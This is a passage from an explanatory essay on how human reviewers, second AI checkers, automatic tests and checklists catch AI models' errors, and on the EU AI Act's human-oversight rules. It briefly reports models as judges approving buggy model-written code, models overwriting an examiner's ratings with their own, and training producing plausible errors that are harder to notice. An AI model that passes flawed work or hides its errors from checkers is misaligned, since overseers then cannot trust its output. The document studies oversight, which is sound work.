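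*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews similar evidence from medicine. In a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any. The review also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. If so, a reviewer who sends all the hard outputs to a human expert may get less scrutiny than she expects. The expert could write down an answer before seeing the model's, but that takes almost as long as doing the work without a model, so it may be practical only for a sample of the outputs.

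### Asking a second checker

A second reader helps if they catch errors the first one missed. Two readers who each catch 80 percent of errors independently will together catch 96 percent, but if they both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing.

AI checkers can catch errors that other AI checkers miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted something false.

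Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up when someone combines checkers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) counted them for a single AI checker run on published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes it flagged, so about one in six was a false alarm. The checker found 60 percent of 90 planted mistakes, doing best on formulas and worst on cross-references.

In both studies, the models checked papers written by people. When a model has also written the work, the checker may miss its errors, since models tend to make the same ones. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), models overrated the correctness of code written by models and underrated that of code written by people. The most common reason they wrongly approved a program was that they had missed a bug, which accounted for 37 percent of cases. In one example, a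 model approved a program that didn't check for missing values, although the task explicitly asked for this.

A checker also needs to know what the work is supposed to do. In an experiment from *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, every time. Five other bugs broke conventions that weren't evident from the code, such as whether aircraft maintenance is due when either of two limits is reached or only when both are. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on how obscure the convention was and which model family reviewed the code. The test was small, but it supports giving the checker the requirements along with the work, which takes little effort.

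A second checker can also introduce errors by "correcting" something that was right. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) therefore proposes judging a reviewing model by the final program rather than by how sensible its comments sound, and counting repairs and new errors separately. A reviewer that repairs eight wrong programs and breaks five correct ones leaves only three more programs correct than before.

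### What reviewers catch

To find out whether people are worse at catching models' errors than other people's, researchers would have to give reviewers naturally occurring errors from both, without saying who made them, and count how many of each they caught. Such an experiment is hard to find, but several others address part of the question.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed Python code. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a language model, and varied which passages had the label between participants. Participants looked at a passage for up to 60 percent longer when it had the label. However, their eyes made jumps of about the same length with or without it, which the researchers interpret as no change in thoroughness. The code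 contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many of them participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an older experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports and planted errors, such as "left" in place of "right". GPT-4 caught about as many errors as the radiologists and took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest person took 25 seconds.

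| Checker | Material | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | Radiology reports | 89.3% |
| Attending radiologists and residents | Radiology reports | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | Radiology reports | 82.7% |
| Best single AI system (Litvak) | Psychology papers | 71% |
| All AI systems together (Litvak) | Psychology papers | 93% |
| AI checker (*To Err Is Human*) | AI research papers | 60% |

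These rates can't be used to rank the checkers across studies, because they come from different errors in different material. They also come from planted errors, which may be easier to deal with than natural ones. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in a first programming course who got code from GPT-4o-mini. If the code was correct, the software usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug. Students were more likely to succeed on their next attempt after a planted bug than after one of the model's own. They could see that a test had failed, so the difference was in repairing errors, not in noticing them. Many of the natural bugs also came from badly worded requests, and such bugs are hard to fix by editing a line of code.

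Having people check machine-written text can be worthwhile. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Speech recognition often produces a wrong word that looks wrong on the page. Omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to the review, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Litvak's AI systems also had difficulty spotting omissions.

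### Automatic tests, repeated runs and checklists

An automatic test doesn't need to be very good to beat a reviewer who can check only a fifth of the work. In the invented example, a test that runs on all 1,000 outputs and catches 40 percent of errors would find about 15, compared with 10 for the reviewer. If she then checked the hard outputs, she would find another 6.

The difficulty in testing is knowing the right result. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but its program requires more than 50. A test with an order of exactly 50 euros triggers the fault. But if a model writes that test by reading the program, it may list a delivery charge as the correct result, and the faulty program will then pass.

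*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) used three standard criteria for a thorough set of tests: run every line, take every branch, and detect small changes deliberately made to the program. Tests that met these criteria triggered between 32 and 39 percent of the faults in model-written programs, but detected only 1 to 2 percent. Detection improved only modestly when models wrote the expected results from the task description.

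These figures apply to faults that are unusually hard to detect. Hamidi and colleagues first discarded 43,272 of 73,785 faulty programs because almost any test exposed the fault, then kept only the hardest to detect for each task. Automatic tests are good at catching most of a model's programming errors, but passing them is weak evidence that no subtle errors remain. Somebody who knows the requirements should check the expected results.

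Running a model several times exposes errors it makes only some of the time. Suppose its first answer to a question is wrong. If it gives that wrong answer on 20 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of two further attempts disagrees is 96 percent. If it does so on 95 percent of attempts, the chance is only 10 percent.

Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of failure when they ran each model three times. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were each perfect in two runs and delivered nothing in the third. GPT-5.5 finished every run but got all eight pieces of information right for only 26 percent of the questions, mainly because it shortened or rewrote the description of what each question tested. Its runs were similar, so someone comparing them could have wrongly concluded that they were accurate. Four models also replaced the examiner's rating of one question with their own, so even agreement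 between models would have been misleading there.

A checklist can catch stable errors if somebody has seen them before. Om Malik, a technology writer, argued in April 2026 that safeguards against human error work because we know how people fail, and that flying became safe only after decades of accident reports. The record for models is still short. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) adds to it by analyzing 86,726 pieces of model-written code that failed to compile or crashed. The code often lacked basic checks on its input or memory use, and both checks would make good checklist items. But a checklist based only on these records would miss programs that compile and run but give the wrong answer.

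An organisation can build its own record of the errors a model makes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used AI to draft 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. They checked 356 of the notes for wrong inclusions, omissions, inventions and bias, and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. A sample used to estimate error rates has to be random, because people who choose which notes to check may pick those that already look odd.

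Checklists are especially useful for catching omissions, because a reviewer who lists what a report must contain before reading it doesn't have to notice a gap in fluent text. A list of a model's weak topics is less useful when most of the model's errors fall outside those topics, as GPT-4o's did in Stringham and colleagues' study.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control the safety of a product. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable the overseers to:

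- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it

The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. When a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it, though there may be exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

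None of these rules apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Commission's timeline gives the same dates. Legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late.

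An overseer can be aware of automation bias without knowing where the errors are. The reviewer in the invented example could distrust the model thoroughly and still check the wrong 200 outputs. The duty to help overseers understand a system's limitations could help her more, if providers fulfil it by giving error rates for each kind of task. Article 14 doesn't require these figures or set the share of errors an overseer should catch.

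### When human intuitions are worth keeping

Reviewers can use human intuitions from the first day with a new model, before anyone has a record of its errors. Within one kind of task, questions that are harder for people are often harder for models too. Even in the invented example, a hard output is more likely to contain an error than an easy one, so a reviewer who only wants to find as many errors as possible should still start with the hard outputs, without assuming that the rest are correct.

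Some knowledge of human slips also helps with checking model output. People sometimes drive home out of habit when they meant to go to the shop. Similarly, a model might give the standard answer to a familiar question even though a detail has been changed, or go back to using the old version of a figure that was corrected halfway through a conversation. Both errors are worth checking for, even though their causes differ from those of human slips.

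An error does the same harm whoever made it. A wrong dose in a routine prescription can do more harm than ten clumsy sentences in a difficult report. A reviewer can therefore keep the habit of checking whatever would do the most harm if it were wrong, as long as she doesn't assume this is the hardest part.

### Making models' errors more human-like

Developers could try to change how models fail instead of changing how people check their output. Schneier and Sanders suggest extending a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Developers would penalise errors more heavily the less sense they make to people. If this worked, existing checks would catch more errors, and people could better judge which tasks to give a model.

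In the invented example, if the model made its 38 errors where a novice would, the reviewer would find 30 of them instead of 10. That assumes she notices every error in the outputs she checks, but an error that a sensible person might make is easier to overlook than an absurd one, such as advice to eat rocks. If she caught only a third of the errors in those outputs, she would again find 10.

Strange errors also have the advantage that people sometimes notice them without a review. If half of the model's 28 errors on easy outputs were absurd enough for users to spot, those 14 and the 10 caught by the reviewer would make 24. If the errors were human-like instead, and nobody spotted the ones on easy outputs, the reviewer would have to catch more than 80 percent of the ones on hard outputs to exceed that total.

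Training has already made some errors harder to notice. For example, the later models that Zhou and colleagues tested gave plausible wrong answers. Raters can penalise only the errors they notice, so the training Schneier and Sanders propose could also make errors harder to notice. A reviewer who shares a common misconception is also less likely to notice it in a model's output.

The proposal would do the most good if it eliminated strange errors without adding plausible ones, but then it would just be a way of making models more accurate. Errors can also be predictable without being human-like, as Anthis and colleagues' comparison with calculators suggests. A model that reliably failed on one describable kind of task would be easier to check than one that made many kinds of human mistakes.
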